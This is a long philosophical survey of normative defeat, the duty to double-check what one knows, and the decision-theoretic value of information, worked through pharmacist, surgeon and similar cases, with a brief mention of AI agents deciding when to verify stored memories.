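Goldberg needs the stronger conclusion that the omission removes the justification, and his critics raise several difficulties for it. Benton, in *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had*, examines a principle that puts a ceiling on how justified a belief can be. If E is the evidence the person has and E\* is the evidence she should have had, the principle says:

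> justification of the belief ≤ the lower of (support from E) and (support from E and E\* together)

Suppose the pharmacist's memory makes it 97 per cent probable that the customer has no allergy, and adding the record would lower this to 5 per cent. If we measure justification by probability, her justification can be no higher than 5 per cent even before she opens the record. When she opens it and reads about the allergy, her justification does not change. Benton finds this strange, because we would expect it to fall when she learns the bad news. Goldberg could say that the unread record lowers her justification only part of the way, but he would then have to say how far. Or he could deny that justification works like a probability, and then he would need another account of how the missing evidence reduces it.

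Benton also thinks that normative defeat can't help to explain knowledge, because whether something is a defeater may depend on what the person knows. Suppose you are in a pub with Blake when a friend texts you to say that Blake is in the park. You haven't read the text yet, though you should have. The text doesn't undermine your belief that Blake is in the pub, because you can see him there. It might well undermine that belief if your only evidence were a note from Blake saying that he was going to the pub. But Goldberg's definition can deal with both cases, because under it, what matters is whether your existing evidence and the text together support your belief, and they do if you can see Blake. The objection is more serious for philosophers who think that a person's evidence consists of what she knows.

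A different problem is that an expectation can be reasonable without anyone being obliged to meet it. Benton imagines a professor who always sends in her referee reports within a week. An editor may reasonably expect the next one within a week, but if she takes ten days, she hasn't broken any rule. Goldberg means expectations that people are entitled to hold others to, not mere predictions, so he needs to explain what distinguishes the two.

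Madison argues that someone can be entitled to an expectation of Goldberg's kind even when it isn't true that the other person ought to meet it. If the rubbish truck explodes on its way to the resident's house and kills the crew, she was still entitled to expect them to empty her bins, but it isn't true that they ought to have done so. Similarly, a customer may be entitled to expect the pharmacist to know what is in his record when, unknown to the customer, the computers are down. So Goldberg's account needs another condition, such as that the person was able to meet the expectation. Madison's objection does little to defend the unwarned pharmacist, whose computer is working.

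Simion raises a more basic objection in *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*. If social practices determine what people are expected to know, then bad practices can make bad beliefs acceptable. She imagines a society where people routinely distrust anyone who reports being sexually assaulted. Nobody there expects anyone to believe the victims, so on Goldberg's view their testimony would not count against a belief that the accused is innocent. Simion says that a society cannot reduce the evidential worth of this testimony by becoming more sexist. Goldberg might reply that only reliable practices generate real entitlements. But in his account an entitlement also depends on whether people have practical reasons to keep up the practice, and Simion points out that they can have such reasons to keep up a terrible one.

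Similarly, if every pharmacist stopped opening records and customers gradually came to accept this, the unwarned pharmacist's belief would become justified on Goldberg's view, even though her memory would be no more reliable and the record would be just as easy to open.

Expectations can also change much faster than that. In Matheson's example, Lenny the lawyer believes, on the evidence he has, that his clients are liable. They expect him to know the relevant law, and if he had looked it up, he would have found overwhelming evidence that they aren't. They leave a message saying they no longer need him, then change their minds and call again before he has heard it. Goldberg's account implies that Lenny's belief was unjustified, became justified after the first call, and became unjustified again after the second, even though he knew about neither call.

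Nottelmann argues in *Against normative defeat* (2021) that normative defeat, if it really happened, would be more bizarre than people generally recognise, whether we explain it by broken obligations or by faulty mental functioning. He proposes that the people in supposed cases of normative defeat have lucky or undeserved justification. On that description, the unwarned pharmacist has a justified belief that she did not earn, just as someone can own money that they did nothing to deserve.

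### A second kind of justification

Evidentialism is only a theory of justification, so it allows a belief that fits the evidence perfectly to have other flaws, such as being false. According to Matheson, Goldberg seems to assume instead that evidentialists can find an epistemic flaw in a belief only if it does not fit the person's evidence. Matheson therefore calls a belief *robustly justified* if it fits the person's evidence and she has also been responsible in gathering evidence on the question. Jackie's belief about the apples is justified but not robustly justified. The same is true of the unwarned pharmacist's belief, assuming that a responsible pharmacist would have opened the record.

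Robust justification is not necessary for knowledge. Sally, for example, is a football fan who has turned off her phone and avoided television so that she can watch a recorded game without knowing the result. A spiteful friend blurts out the score. Sally now knows who won, although she did everything she could to avoid evidence.

Matheson also describes two economists, Pat and Kat, whose job is to find out whether a tax plan will add to the deficit. Kat works on the question for a month. Pat watches the World Cup, overhears Kat tell a friend in a bar that the plan will add to the deficit, and believes her. Both know the answer, but something seems wrong with Pat's belief. Robust justification can explain this because Pat did not do the work, but normative defeat can't, because the work would have led her to the same conclusion.

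He also finds it odd that, on Goldberg's view, evidence a person never gathered can count against her belief but never in its favour. Goldberg has a fair answer to this objection. A student can lose marks for homework she didn't hand in, but she can't gain marks for how good it would have been.

Goldberg has a harder time saying what the unwarned pharmacist should believe instead. Her belief is unjustified on his view, but she has good evidence that the customer has no allergy and no evidence that he does. If she suspended judgment without opening the record, she would be ignoring a clear memory for no reason she could give. Goldberg could say she should open the record, but that leaves open what she should believe until she does.

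*Justification, Responsibility, and a Duty to Acquire Evidence* (2023), a University of Rochester dissertation, takes a related approach that keeps the evidentialist account of justification and adds a limited duty. A person has an epistemic duty to acquire evidence only if her existing evidence gives her an interest in the question, and she has good reason to think that the new evidence is easy to get, that she can understand it and that there is a significant chance it will change her mind. The warned pharmacist plainly has this duty. The unwarned one may not, because her clear memory gives her reason to think that the record would probably agree with it. If she doesn't have the duty, her failure to look isn't even an epistemic fault, though it may still be a professional one.

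### Double-checking after a warning

In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check*, Palmira tries to explain cases like the warned pharmacist's without appealing to defeat. The colleague's remark is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well someone has formed a belief rather than about the belief's subject matter. In Palmira's example, Andrea adds up her restaurant bill in her head and gets $45. A trustworthy source then tells her that she has taken a pill that probably makes her arithmetic unreliable without her noticing. The pill has had no effect, and $45 is right.

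Palmira argues that Andrea ought to double-check. She could do this directly, with a calculator, or indirectly, by finding out whether the pill has affected her. Normally such a pill would work, and checking would then reveal her mistake, so checking is a reliable way for people in her position to find out what they owe. Two principles connect this duty to her belief:

- If someone ought to double-check whether something is true, she ought not to treat the question as settled.
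- If she is permitted to go on believing it, she is permitted to treat the question as settled.

Treating a question as settled means declining to look into it any further. Andrea ought not to do that, so she may not go on believing that the bill is $45. By the same argument, the warned pharmacist may not go on believing that the customer has no allergy.

Palmira's second principle implies nothing about the unwarned pharmacist, because she has received no higher-order evidence. She may have a practical duty to check because the customer is about to take the drug, but the principle is only about epistemic permission. If a secret service receives credible intelligence that another country is planning a nuclear attack, it may be epistemically permitted to believe that the attack is being planned, even though it ought, for practical reasons, to investigate further.

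Some philosophers will think that this reverses the explanation, and that Andrea ought to check because she has already lost her right to the belief. Palmira answers that we can see why it makes sense to check after a warning without first deciding whether the warning defeats the belief. That is a reasonable defence of the duty to check, but the conclusion about belief also depends on the second principle, which this answer doesn't support.

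Palmira's second principle has a consequence she does not intend. Suppose Flores and Woodard are right that people can have an epistemic duty to gather evidence without any warning, and that the unwarned pharmacist has such a duty to double-check the allergy. Palmira's two principles then imply that the pharmacist isn't permitted to keep her belief. Evidence she never gathered would therefore affect what she may believe, without any appeal to Goldberg's expectations. Anyone who thinks she had an epistemic duty to look but was justified in her belief has to reject one of the two principles. The second is more doubtful, because it seems possible to have good enough evidence for a belief and still need to investigate further.

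### Where the views really differ

All sides can agree that the warned pharmacist should not go on believing as she did, but they disagree about what else she has to do. Suppose she stops believing that the customer has no allergy, asks a colleague to serve him and goes to lunch. If the warning simply defeats her belief, she has responded to it properly. According to Palmira, she still has an epistemic duty to double-check, though practical considerations may outweigh it. The simpler view seems better here, because it is hard to see what she is still doing wrong as a believer once she has no opinion on the matter.

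We can see where the views disagree about the unwarned pharmacist by changing what is in the record. In the table, we assume that a responsible pharmacist would have opened the record.

| View | If the record lists an allergy | If the record agrees with her memory |
|---|---|---|
| Feldman and Conee | Justified | Justified |
| Goldberg | Unjustified | Justified |
| Kornblith | Unjustified | Unjustified |
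| Matheson | Justified, but not robustly | Justified, but not robustly |

Kornblith and Matheson differ here mostly in how they use the word "justified". Both think that the pharmacist's memory supports her belief, that she was irresponsible not to look, and that what she would have found makes no difference. Kornblith requires responsible inquiry for justification, while Matheson requires it for an extra status that he calls by another name. Feldman and Conee could accept that status without changing their theory. Flores and Woodard argue that whether we call the pharmacist's fault "epistemic" or "professional" is more than a question about words, because it affects whether we should trust what she tells us.

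Goldberg's disagreement with the others is substantive rather than verbal, because only his verdict depends on what is in the unread record. This dependence is also the least attractive feature of his view. If the fault lies in not looking, it should be the same whether or not there was anything to find. Clifford similarly thought the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

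The disagreement also affects what the pharmacist can know. Suppose the hospital meant to add the allergy to the brother's record and put it in this customer's by mistake. Her belief that the customer has no allergy is then true, and she accurately remembers what he told her. Goldberg treats justification as necessary for knowledge, so he has to say that she does not know he has no allergy, because a clerical error she has never seen removed her justification. On Matheson's view, she may still know it even though she failed to look. Madison similarly thinks that in Harman's case of the unopened letters, you probably do know that Donald is in Italy. You are lucky not to have read the misleading letters yet, but given the evidence you have, it is no accident that you are right.

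## Can someone know something and still need to check it before acting?

The pharmacist may have been wrong to hand over the penicillin without checking the customer's record, even if nothing was wrong with her belief. Suppose she believes he has no allergy because she accurately remembers his answer, and she is right, as the record would confirm. Most people would say she knows this. But if she knows, it is hard to see why she should have to open the record before she acts.

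Hawthorne and Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Action*, defend a principle on which she wouldn't have to. It applies to choices that depend on a claim, meaning that the best option if the claim is true differs from the best option if it is false. For such choices:

> A person may treat the claim as a reason for acting if and only if she knows it.

The pharmacist's choice depends on whether the customer is allergic to penicillin, which is the best drug for him if he isn't but dangerous if he is.

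The principle is appealing because it explains many everyday criticisms. Hannah follows a hunch about where a restaurant is and leads Sarah down the wrong street, and Sarah complains that Hannah didn't know it was there. A doctor who uses a needle without knowing it is safe is negligent, even if the needle turns out to be clean. In a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a $5,000 prize, your ticket is almost certain to lose, but it would be absurd to sell it for a cent on the grounds that it will lose. Hawthorne and Stanley say the natural explanation is that you don't know it will lose.

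These examples suggest that acting on a claim requires knowledge. The other half of the principle, that knowledge is enough, is what matters for skipped checks. Some philosophers find this half harmless. *Must We Act Only on What We Know?* asks what more anyone could need: "Superknowledge?" People also defend themselves by citing what they know. For example, if you are still at your desk at noon and have a lunch date at one, you can tell a worried colleague that you know there is an express train at 12.20.

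In *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, Brown (2008) replies that we can defend an action by citing something that isn't always enough to justify it. You might defend giving Alison the biggest portion of stew by saying that she is training for a marathon, but that would be a poor defence if Sarah were starving. We also criticise people for lacking something stronger than knowledge, as when a mother tells her daughter that she shouldn't have stayed so late at a party because she wasn't certain there would be a bus.

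### The surgeon and the notes

In Brown's best-known counterexample, a surgeon examines a patient with a diseased left kidney in the morning and decides to remove it that afternoon. When the patient is on the operating table, she stops to read his notes. A puzzled student asks a nurse whether the surgeon knows which kidney it is. The nurse answers that of course the surgeon knows, but she shouldn't operate before checking the records, because it would be terrible to remove the wrong kidney.

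The nurse's answer sounds sensible, but it conflicts with the principle. Each of these four claims is plausible, and they cannot all be true:

1. The surgeon knows that the left kidney is the diseased one.
2. If she knows this, she may rely on it in deciding what to do.
3. If she may rely on it, she may operate without checking the notes.
4. She may not operate without checking the notes.

The first three claims imply that the surgeon may operate without checking, which contradicts the fourth. Brown rejects the second claim, which applies the principle to the surgeon. Anyone who keeps the principle has to say that the surgeon doesn't know, that she must check for some reason that doesn't stop her relying on what she knows, or that she may operate without checking.

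### Do high stakes destroy knowledge?

Defenders of pragmatic encroachment, who think the stakes can affect what a person knows, can say that the surgeon knew which kidney it was while chatting over lunch but stopped knowing when she picked up the scalpel.

The usual argument that knowledge can depend on what is at stake starts from a case of Keith DeRose's. A man believes that his bank will be open on Saturday because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. If it doesn't much matter when he pays in his cheques, he can skip Friday's long queue and come back the next day. But if he will be in serious trouble unless he pays them in before Monday, he should go in and ask about Saturday's hours. His evidence is the same either way. So if people may rely on what they know and nothing else, he knows that the bank will be open when little depends on it, but not when a lot does. Fantl and McGrath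 argue this way in *Knowledge in an Uncertain World*, starting from the principle that it is proper to act on what you know.

They also offer a test, on which you know something only if it is rational for you to do whatever would be rational on the assumption that it is true. Woodard's *Why Double-Check?* applies this test to LeBron, who believes that the train at platform A goes to Manhattan. Taking the wrong train would be a minor nuisance, but asking somebody would be an even smaller one, so he should ask. If we assume that the train does go to Manhattan, though, it would be rational not to ask, because asking would waste effort. So by this test, LeBron doesn't know that the train goes to Manhattan.

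Very little is at stake for LeBron, but he loses his knowledge because the check is so easy that even a small risk makes it worth doing. The pharmacist's check takes one click, so on this view she could lose her knowledge over a risk much less serious than an allergic reaction. People can easily check many of the things they ordinarily take themselves to know, and the view threatens all of that knowledge.

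Brown has several objections. The nurse says outright that the surgeon knows, and we have no trouble understanding her. In another of Brown's cases, a lecturer tells a student that she has passed, relying on his memory of that morning's exam meeting. A colleague complains that the lecturer should have had the list in front of him, and the lecturer replies that he knew she had passed. The colleague answers, "That's not the point," but doesn't deny that the lecturer knew.

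Brown also describes a bet with low stakes but terrible odds. Liz, who knows she was born in England, will win a tiny fraction of a penny if she was born there and lose £3 if she wasn't. It would be silly to accept. Hawthorne and Stanley concede that appealing to high stakes doesn't help here. They hold that whatever a person knows has a probability of 1 for her, and if Liz is certain to win, even a tiny gain makes the bet worth taking. Someone who defends the principle by relying only on stakes therefore has to say that she ought to take it.

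Finally, Brown points out that people often use the principle to argue for pragmatic encroachment, so they cannot then use pragmatic encroachment to defend the principle against the surgeon case. She allows that someone might instead propose both together as the best explanation of all the cases. But suppose the customer's neighbour heard his answer too and remembers it as well as the pharmacist does. On that explanation, the neighbour may know that the customer has no allergy while the pharmacist, who has to act on it, does not. It would be odd for her to say, "He knows, but I don't." *From SSI to Contextualism* (2025) argues that defenders of this kind of view can't deal with such judgments about other people's knowledge without giving up something central to their view.

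### Does acting take more than knowledge?

Brown's own solution is that the surgeon knows, but knowledge isn't enough in her situation. Two people can know the same thing while one is in a stronger position to judge it. Suppose one person reads in the paper that a film starts at seven, and another reads the same listing and also calls the cinema. Both know when the film starts, but only the second can rule out a change since the paper went to press. Brown thinks that situations differ in how strong a position they require. Knowledge is often enough, and sometimes less will do, but a surgeon needs to be in a stronger position than knowledge requires before she operates.

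Brown thinks no single standard is enough in every situation, so she doesn't replace knowledge with a higher fixed standard. She can accept that if we required the surgeon to know that she knows, somebody could describe an even riskier operation for which that wasn't enough.

Hawthorne and Stanley explain cases like the surgeon's differently. They distinguish what someone does on one occasion from the character she shows in doing it. If the surgeon knows and cuts without checking, she acts and reasons as she should, but she shows a habit that could hurt a patient on a day when she only thinks she knows. We then mistake a fault in her character for a fault in her reasoning. They also suggest that a person who knows he has turned off the coffee pot, but feels anxious, ought not to go back and look, though we would excuse him if he did.

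Brown answers that the habit is a serious fault only if the surgeon could easily have been wrong in this way. But many philosophers think that a person who could easily have been wrong doesn't know. If such mistakes are rare enough for her to know, the habit will rarely do harm, and people reasonably have many such habits. For example, everyone who crosses a road when it looks clear will occasionally be wrong. This is a strong reply, though it may not cover surgery completely. A habit that goes wrong once in ten thousand operations may be compatible with knowing on each occasion, but a hospital would still want to break it.

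Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, challenges Brown's solution by continuing her story. The surgeon has read the notes once a minute for sixteen minutes, and she puts down the scalpel to read them again. The student asks why, and the nurse gives the same answer as before. This time it is a bad answer, although removing the wrong kidney would be just as terrible. Weatherson says anyone who thinks knowledge isn't enough for action has to explain why we don't check a third and a fourth time.

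Brown's view could explain why one check is enough. On her view, the surgeon needs a position strong enough for the operation, and reading the notes once probably gives her one. It protects her against having misremembered the morning, a mistake busy surgeons make. A seventeenth reading would protect her only against having misread the notes all sixteen times before, which is much less likely.

### Is the check part of the job?

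In his own account of the surgeon, Weatherson accepts both that she has the knowledge and that the principle is true. He thinks she should check the notes because "always check the notes before removing an organ" is a good rule, even though following it makes no difference in most operations. He compares her to an inspector whose job includes random visits and who draws the name of an establishment he inspected a few days ago. The inspector knows everything there is in order, but he still has to go.

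On this account, a person can know something and still be open to criticism for acting on it. Her knowledge rules out only the criticism that what she is relying on might be false. If the surgeon skips the notes, we can still criticize her for breaking a rule that protects patients, without implying that her belief is defective. Woodard mentions a similar view, on which the reason the surgeon should check is purely practical or comes from her role.

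This works well for the surgeon, but less well for other people who should check. In another of Brown's cases, a man whose wife has had an affair learns that his friend has known about it for weeks. The friend admits this but says it would have been wrong to speak before being absolutely sure, because of the damage that speaking would do to the marriage. Friendship has no written rules, and Brown stipulates that the friend had no other reason to keep quiet, such as a promise. Weatherson considers this a harder case for his side and responds that the friend didn't really know. He thinks we sometimes use "knew" loosely, as when a fan says after a defeat, "I knew we were going to mess it up."

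That is possible, but the friend may have had excellent evidence. If he had seen the couple together twice, we would naturally say that he knew, yet he could still reasonably want to be surer before he spoke. The surgeon's job also doesn't seem to explain why she should check when there is no rule requiring it. If she were working alone in a field hospital with the notes beside her, most of us would still expect her to look at them. Weatherson could say that she should adopt the rule for herself, but her reason for adopting it would be the danger of being wrong about a kidney.

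### What is there to gain from checking what you know?

If it were irrational to check what one already knows, the surgeon could hardly have a duty to do so. Woodard, who argued jointly with Flores that there are epistemic norms on gathering evidence, contends that such checking is often perfectly rational. She distinguishes real checking from going through the motions. Eliza, who is certain she bought cinema tickets, is going through the motions when she looks up the confirmation only to reassure an anxious friend. Gwenyth, who thinks she bought tickets and looks because she wants to make sure, is really checking. Woodard claims that someone can check as Gwenyth does while knowing the answer the whole time.

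Her main reason is that checking can improve knowledge someone already has. It can add certainty. Deming knows that she locked her front door, but she goes back and tries the handle to be sure. Checking can also make a belief more resilient, meaning less likely to be abandoned when new evidence comes in. Sam remembers packing a bottle of sriracha on Monday for a trip on Saturday. By Thursday the memory is less vivid, so he looks in his bag, and afterwards he is less likely to start doubting that he packed it.

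A check can also make a belief more sensitive to error. Biologists used light microscopes to establish that blood platelets contain structures called dense bodies. Carla's team looks for them with an electron microscope, which works by a different physical process. If the light microscopes had produced a false result, the electron microscope would have a good chance of revealing it.

*Checking and the Argument from Inquiry* explains that, for Guido Melchior, checking requires this kind of sensitivity. On his view, you check whether something is true only if your method would not have indicated that it was true if it had been false. Suppose you drop a rubbish bag down the chute of a tall building. You know that it will soon be in the basement, but you would still have believed that if it had snagged on the way. So you know where the bag is going, but you haven't checked, which would require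 going down to look.

The pharmacist could gain in all three ways by opening the record. She would be more certain, she would be less likely to waver if somebody questioned her memory tomorrow, and she might discover an allergy the customer had developed since she asked him, which even an accurate memory of his answer could not reveal.

Woodard also appeals to how people talk. It sounds wrong to say, "I know that I bought the movie tickets, but I wonder whether I did," but fine to say that you know you bought them and are double-checking "just to be sure". If knowing and checking were incompatible, the second remark should sound as bad as the first. Fantl and McGrath suggest that such remarks sound acceptable only because we imagine the speaker wavering halfway through. To rule this out, Woodard puts the knowledge and the check into a single thought. It still sounds fine to say, "Although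 I know that the boat is seaworthy, I'd better check", again just to be certain.

She concedes that saying "I know, but I'll check" without giving a reason often sounds odd. She thinks this is because knowledge is usually all we want, so we are surprised when someone goes further, just as students are surprised when a classmate does all the optional reading. Her explanation is plausible. The linguistic evidence does show that we don't ordinarily treat knowing and checking as contradictory, but it is weaker evidence that the speakers really know, since Weatherson is right that we use "know" loosely.

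### Do you have to stop believing while you check?

Some philosophers think that a person shouldn't inquire into a question while she knows the answer. Jane Friedman says this in a 2017 paper that both Woodard and Weatherson quote. She argues that inquiring into a question involves suspending judgment about it, and that we shouldn't suspend judgment about something while believing it. This would explain why it is strange to say that you know who won the 2016 presidential election but are curious about who won.

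Friedman (2019), in *Checking Again*, allows more double-checking than that suggests. She imagines someone who looks at the stove dial before leaving home, comes back to look again, feels the burner, telephones a neighbour and then asks a friend to go round. The evidence that the stove is off improves with each check, yet the person is doing something wrong beyond wasting time. Friedman's explanation is that each new check requires the person to suspend judgment again, and eventually the evidence is too good to justify this.

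Before that point, Friedman thinks, the same evidence can justify either believing or suspending judgment. So a person who knows that the stove is off can reopen the question and check again without doing anything wrong. Friedman is less comfortable with someone doing this while fully aware that they know, since it is unclear what they would be checking.

Friedman and Woodard agree that people who know something may double-check it, but they disagree about whether the checker should keep believing it in the meantime. Woodard thinks the checker can, because a person can believe something and still be open to finding out that it is wrong. She also compares two students who know the answers to an exam. Alysha prepared so well that she finishes ten minutes early and checks her work, while Brad has no time to check his. It would be strange if Alysha had to give up her knowledge for those ten minutes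 while Brad kept his, just because she was more careful.

Woodard seems right about ordinary checks. If someone asked the pharmacist about the allergy while the record was loading, she would probably say, "No, I'm just making sure", and that doesn't sound like someone who has suspended judgment. But even if Friedman is right, the pharmacist's belief could still have been justified before she looked. If her evidence justified both believing and suspending judgment, she was justified in believing as she did, and she could also have suspended judgment in order to check.

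The usual argument that inquiry has to stop at knowledge is that inquiry aims at knowledge and it is irrational to pursue an aim you have already achieved. In *Inquiring and Making Sure*, Haziza accepts that inquiry aims at knowledge but denies that pursuing an achieved aim is always irrational. Suppose Beth has promised to wake her roommate Ann at seven. It is perfectly rational for Beth to knock on the door if she doesn't know that Ann woke up two minutes ago. Likewise, a surgeon who knows which kidney to remove, but isn't completely sure that she knows, can rationally read the notes to make sure that she does.

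This explains the surgeon better than it explains Carla's team. The biologists could be quite sure that they know dense bodies exist and still want confirmation from a different kind of microscope. Haziza could say that they want to be even surer that they know, but Woodard's explanation, that they want better evidence about platelets, is simpler.

Weatherson answers a different argument for ending inquiry once you know the answer. If you may rely on whatever you know, it seems you could finish any check at once by reasoning, "The left kidney is diseased, so the left kidney is diseased." He replies that we often have good reason not to use everything we know. Florian weighs his coffee beans on an excellent set of scales and then wonders whether the scales still work. He can't find out by reasoning that they work because they show 24 grams and he has 24 grams of beans. He has to use another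 set, even a less reliable one, because only a second set could show that the first is wrong. In the same way, the pharmacist can know that the customer has no allergy and set that knowledge aside while she reads the record, since relying on it would defeat the purpose of looking.

### A wrong action and a justified belief

Woodard argues that people may double-check what they know. She also discusses the stronger claim that they sometimes must, which she thinks is less paradoxical than it looks but doesn't endorse. To conclude that the pharmacist acted wrongly, we also need a judgment like Brown's about the surgeon, that it is wrong to go ahead without checking. That judgment is easy to accept when a mistake could kill someone and the record is one click away.

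If both are right, the pharmacist whose record agrees with her memory knows that the customer has no allergy, but she is still wrong to hand over the penicillin without checking. Assuming that knowledge requires justification, her belief is also justified. So we can't use Fantl and McGrath's principle to argue that her belief must be unjustified because she wasn't warranted in acting on it. We would also have to reject or restrict Palmira's view that someone who ought to double-check must not keep her belief, at least if the pharmacist's duty to check is epistemic.

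Weatherson would resist this conclusion in some cases, even though he accepts that the surgeon still knows. He imagines two people with equally good evidence for a true belief who act on it without checking, at some risk to others. One skips the check because it would interrupt a rescue, and the other because it would interrupt an evening on social media. Weatherson thinks only the rescuer knows, because in his view acting on what you know isn't reckless, and the person on social media is being reckless. He admits that our intuitions about the two people don't show this directly, and that his conclusion depends on his principle about recklessness.

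His view doesn't clearly settle whether the pharmacist knows. If she has to open the record because that is a good rule for pharmacists, she can know without looking, as the surgeon does. If she has to open it because her memory might be wrong, she doesn't know. But the rule is good because pharmacists' memories are sometimes wrong, so the two reasons are hard to separate.

It seems better to give up the principle about recklessness. The rescuer and the person on social media have the same evidence, and they would be equally good people to ask whether their belief is true. They differ in how much they cared about the people at risk, and we can blame the careless one for that without denying that he knew. Likewise, the unwarned pharmacist needs to change what she does before handing over a drug, but she has no reason yet to change her mind about the customer.

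## When is a check worth its cost?

If the pharmacist confirmed every clear memory before acting on it, she would never get through the queue. So if she was wrong to hand over the penicillin without opening the record, that check must differ from the many others that aren't worth making. According to decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, a check is worth making only if its result could change what she does and the expected benefit of that change is greater than the cost of checking.

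*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to AI agents that rely on memories from earlier sessions. In its example, an agent stored a shipping address sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably send printed documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable. The memory is equally reliable in both cases, but a mistake would be worse in the second.

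To apply the test to the pharmacist, suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that her memory is wrong and the customer is allergic. If he is allergic, giving him penicillin would do a harm of 1,000, on a scale where the trouble of opening the record counts as 1. Withholding the drug does a harm of 30 whether or not he is allergic, because it delays his treatment.

### A record that is always right

The expected cost of an option is the sum of its possible costs, each multiplied by its probability. Handing over the drug unchecked has an expected cost of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, and withholding it costs 30. If the record is always right, opening it costs 1, and there is a 2 per cent chance that she finds an allergy and has to withhold the drug, so the expected cost of checking is 1 + 0.02 × 30 = 1.6. The value of information is how much the check lowers the expected cost of her decision. Here it is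 19.4 before subtracting the cost of the check and 18.4 afterwards.

If the worst that could happen were a rash, the check might not be worth making. The expected loss from handing over the drug unchecked is less than 1.6 whenever the harm is below 80, so in those cases she should not check. If the harm is below 30, the check is worthless even if it is free, because she would give him the drug even if she knew he was allergic. The rash would be less bad than the delay. Wang and colleagues credit Ronald Howard's 1966 work with the general point that a check has no value if it can't change what someone does, however much uncertainty it removes.

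Looking at the record helps only if the pharmacist might withhold the drug because of what she finds, since looking doesn't change whether the customer is allergic. Suppose she will hand over the drug whatever the record shows. There is a 98 per cent chance that looking will lower her expected loss from 20 to 0, and a 2 per cent chance that it will raise it to 1,000. The average is 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, the same as before she looked. Wang and colleagues make this point when they remark that information never lowers the expected loss of a fixed action. A program that scored each check by how much it reduced the risk of an action already chosen would therefore never check anything.

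### Why free evidence never hurts on average

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal agent never does worse, in expectation, by looking at free evidence before choosing. Good was answering A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer to bet on a horse using everything we know about the race rather than part of it (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931.

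The pharmacist's case shows how the proof works. The check is free in this case, and each entry in this table is the cost of an option given a particular result, multiplied by the probability of that result.

| | Record shows no allergy | Record lists an allergy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over regardless | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Withhold regardless | 29.4 | 0.6 | 30 |
| Look, then choose | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

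If she doesn't look, she has to take one of the top two rows as a whole. If she looks, she can take the lower figure in each column, and those figures can't add up to more than either row's total. This holds for any number of options and results. Looking lowers the total unless one option is at least as good as the others whatever she finds.

Good noticed that Ayer's challenge was about evidence people already have, whereas his own proof was about gathering more. He replied that we can treat our existing evidence as a record, and consulting it as another observation. So the same test covers internal checks. Someone who uses it doesn't have to distinguish recalling a prescription from clicking on a screen, as Goldman does, except by the time and effort each takes.

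Drawing conclusions poses a difficulty, because an ideal agent has already drawn them all and has nothing to gain by thinking. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, deals with this by adopting Ian Hacking's idea that we can treat a possibility as open for someone until she has ruled it out, even if it contradicts what she knows. On that approach, the pharmacist who has not connected the winter prescription with the doctor's habit can still gain by thinking about them.

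Good's theorem is about averages, and true evidence can still lead someone to a worse result in a particular case. In Pettigrew's example, you think it equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 1 if it is rainy. At first you should stay in, because going out is worth only 7 on average. Then you learn that it isn't raining, which raises the average to 10, so you go out. If it is windy, you get 6, but without the evidence you would have stayed in and got 8.

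The theorem also assumes that you understand how your evidence was produced. Pettigrew imagines a man with a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If it is rose or teal, the man tells you "rose or teal", and if it is ochre, he tells you "teal or ochre". If you take his answer at face value, your confidence in teal rises from a third to a half whatever he says, and you may accept a bet on teal that you would sensibly have refused before. To avoid this, you have to consider what he would have said in each case. You can then infer from "teal or ochre" that the handkerchief is ochre.

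### A record that is sometimes wrong

Now suppose that the record is right only 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the customer is allergic. Of 1,000 customers whom the pharmacist remembers equally well, 20 are allergic. The record will show no allergy for 882 of those who aren't allergic and for 2 of those who are. It will list an allergy for 98 who aren't allergic and 18 who are. So if the record shows no allergy, as she remembers, the chance of an allergy falls to 2 in 884, or about 0.2 per cent. If it lists one, the chance rises to 18 in 116, or about 16 per cent.

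Wang and colleagues prove a proposition about cases like this. Let θ be the harm if the memory is wrong, κ the cost of withholding and c the cost of the check. Let π be the probability that the check agrees with the memory, and let p⁺ and p⁻ be the chances that the memory is wrong after the check agrees or disagrees. Then:

> expected cost of checking = c + π × min(p⁺θ, κ) + (1 − π) × min(p⁻θ, κ)

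Here "min" means the lower of the two figures, because the person chooses the option that costs less after seeing the result. For a wide range of harms, the pharmacist would hand over the drug if the record agreed with her and withhold it if not. The expected cost of checking is then 1 + 0.002θ + 0.116 × 30, or 4.48 + 0.002θ. Without checking, handing over the drug has an expected cost of 0.02θ, which is lower if the harm is below about 249, and withholding it costs 30, which is lower if the harm exceeds 12,760. She should check the record if the harm is between those two figures.

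| Harm if her memory is wrong | Hand over unchecked | Check first | Withhold unchecked | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 30 | Hand over |
| 1,000 | 20 | 6.48 | 30 | Check |
| 13,000 | 260 | 30.48 | 30 | Withhold |
| 20,000 | 400 | 31 | 30 | Withhold |

So a greater danger can make a check less worthwhile. With a harm of 20,000, even a record that matched her memory would leave too much risk for her to hand over the drug, so checking could not change her decision. This is true whenever the harm is above 13,260. From 12,760 up to that figure, a matching record would still make it right to hand over the drug, but she would gain too little to justify looking. With a perfect record, no harm would be too great for the check to be worthwhile, because a match would remove all doubt.

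The proposition allows for only one check, but two checks can be worth making together even when neither is worth making alone. Suppose the pharmacist can also phone the customer's doctor, at a cost of 1, and that the doctor is right 90 per cent of the time, with errors independent of the record's. With a harm of 20,000, she could open the record, phone the doctor if it shows no allergy, and hand over the drug only if the doctor also says there is none. That plan has an expected cost of about 12, compared with 30 for withholding the drug at once. Wang and colleagues let their software look two checks ahead for this reason.

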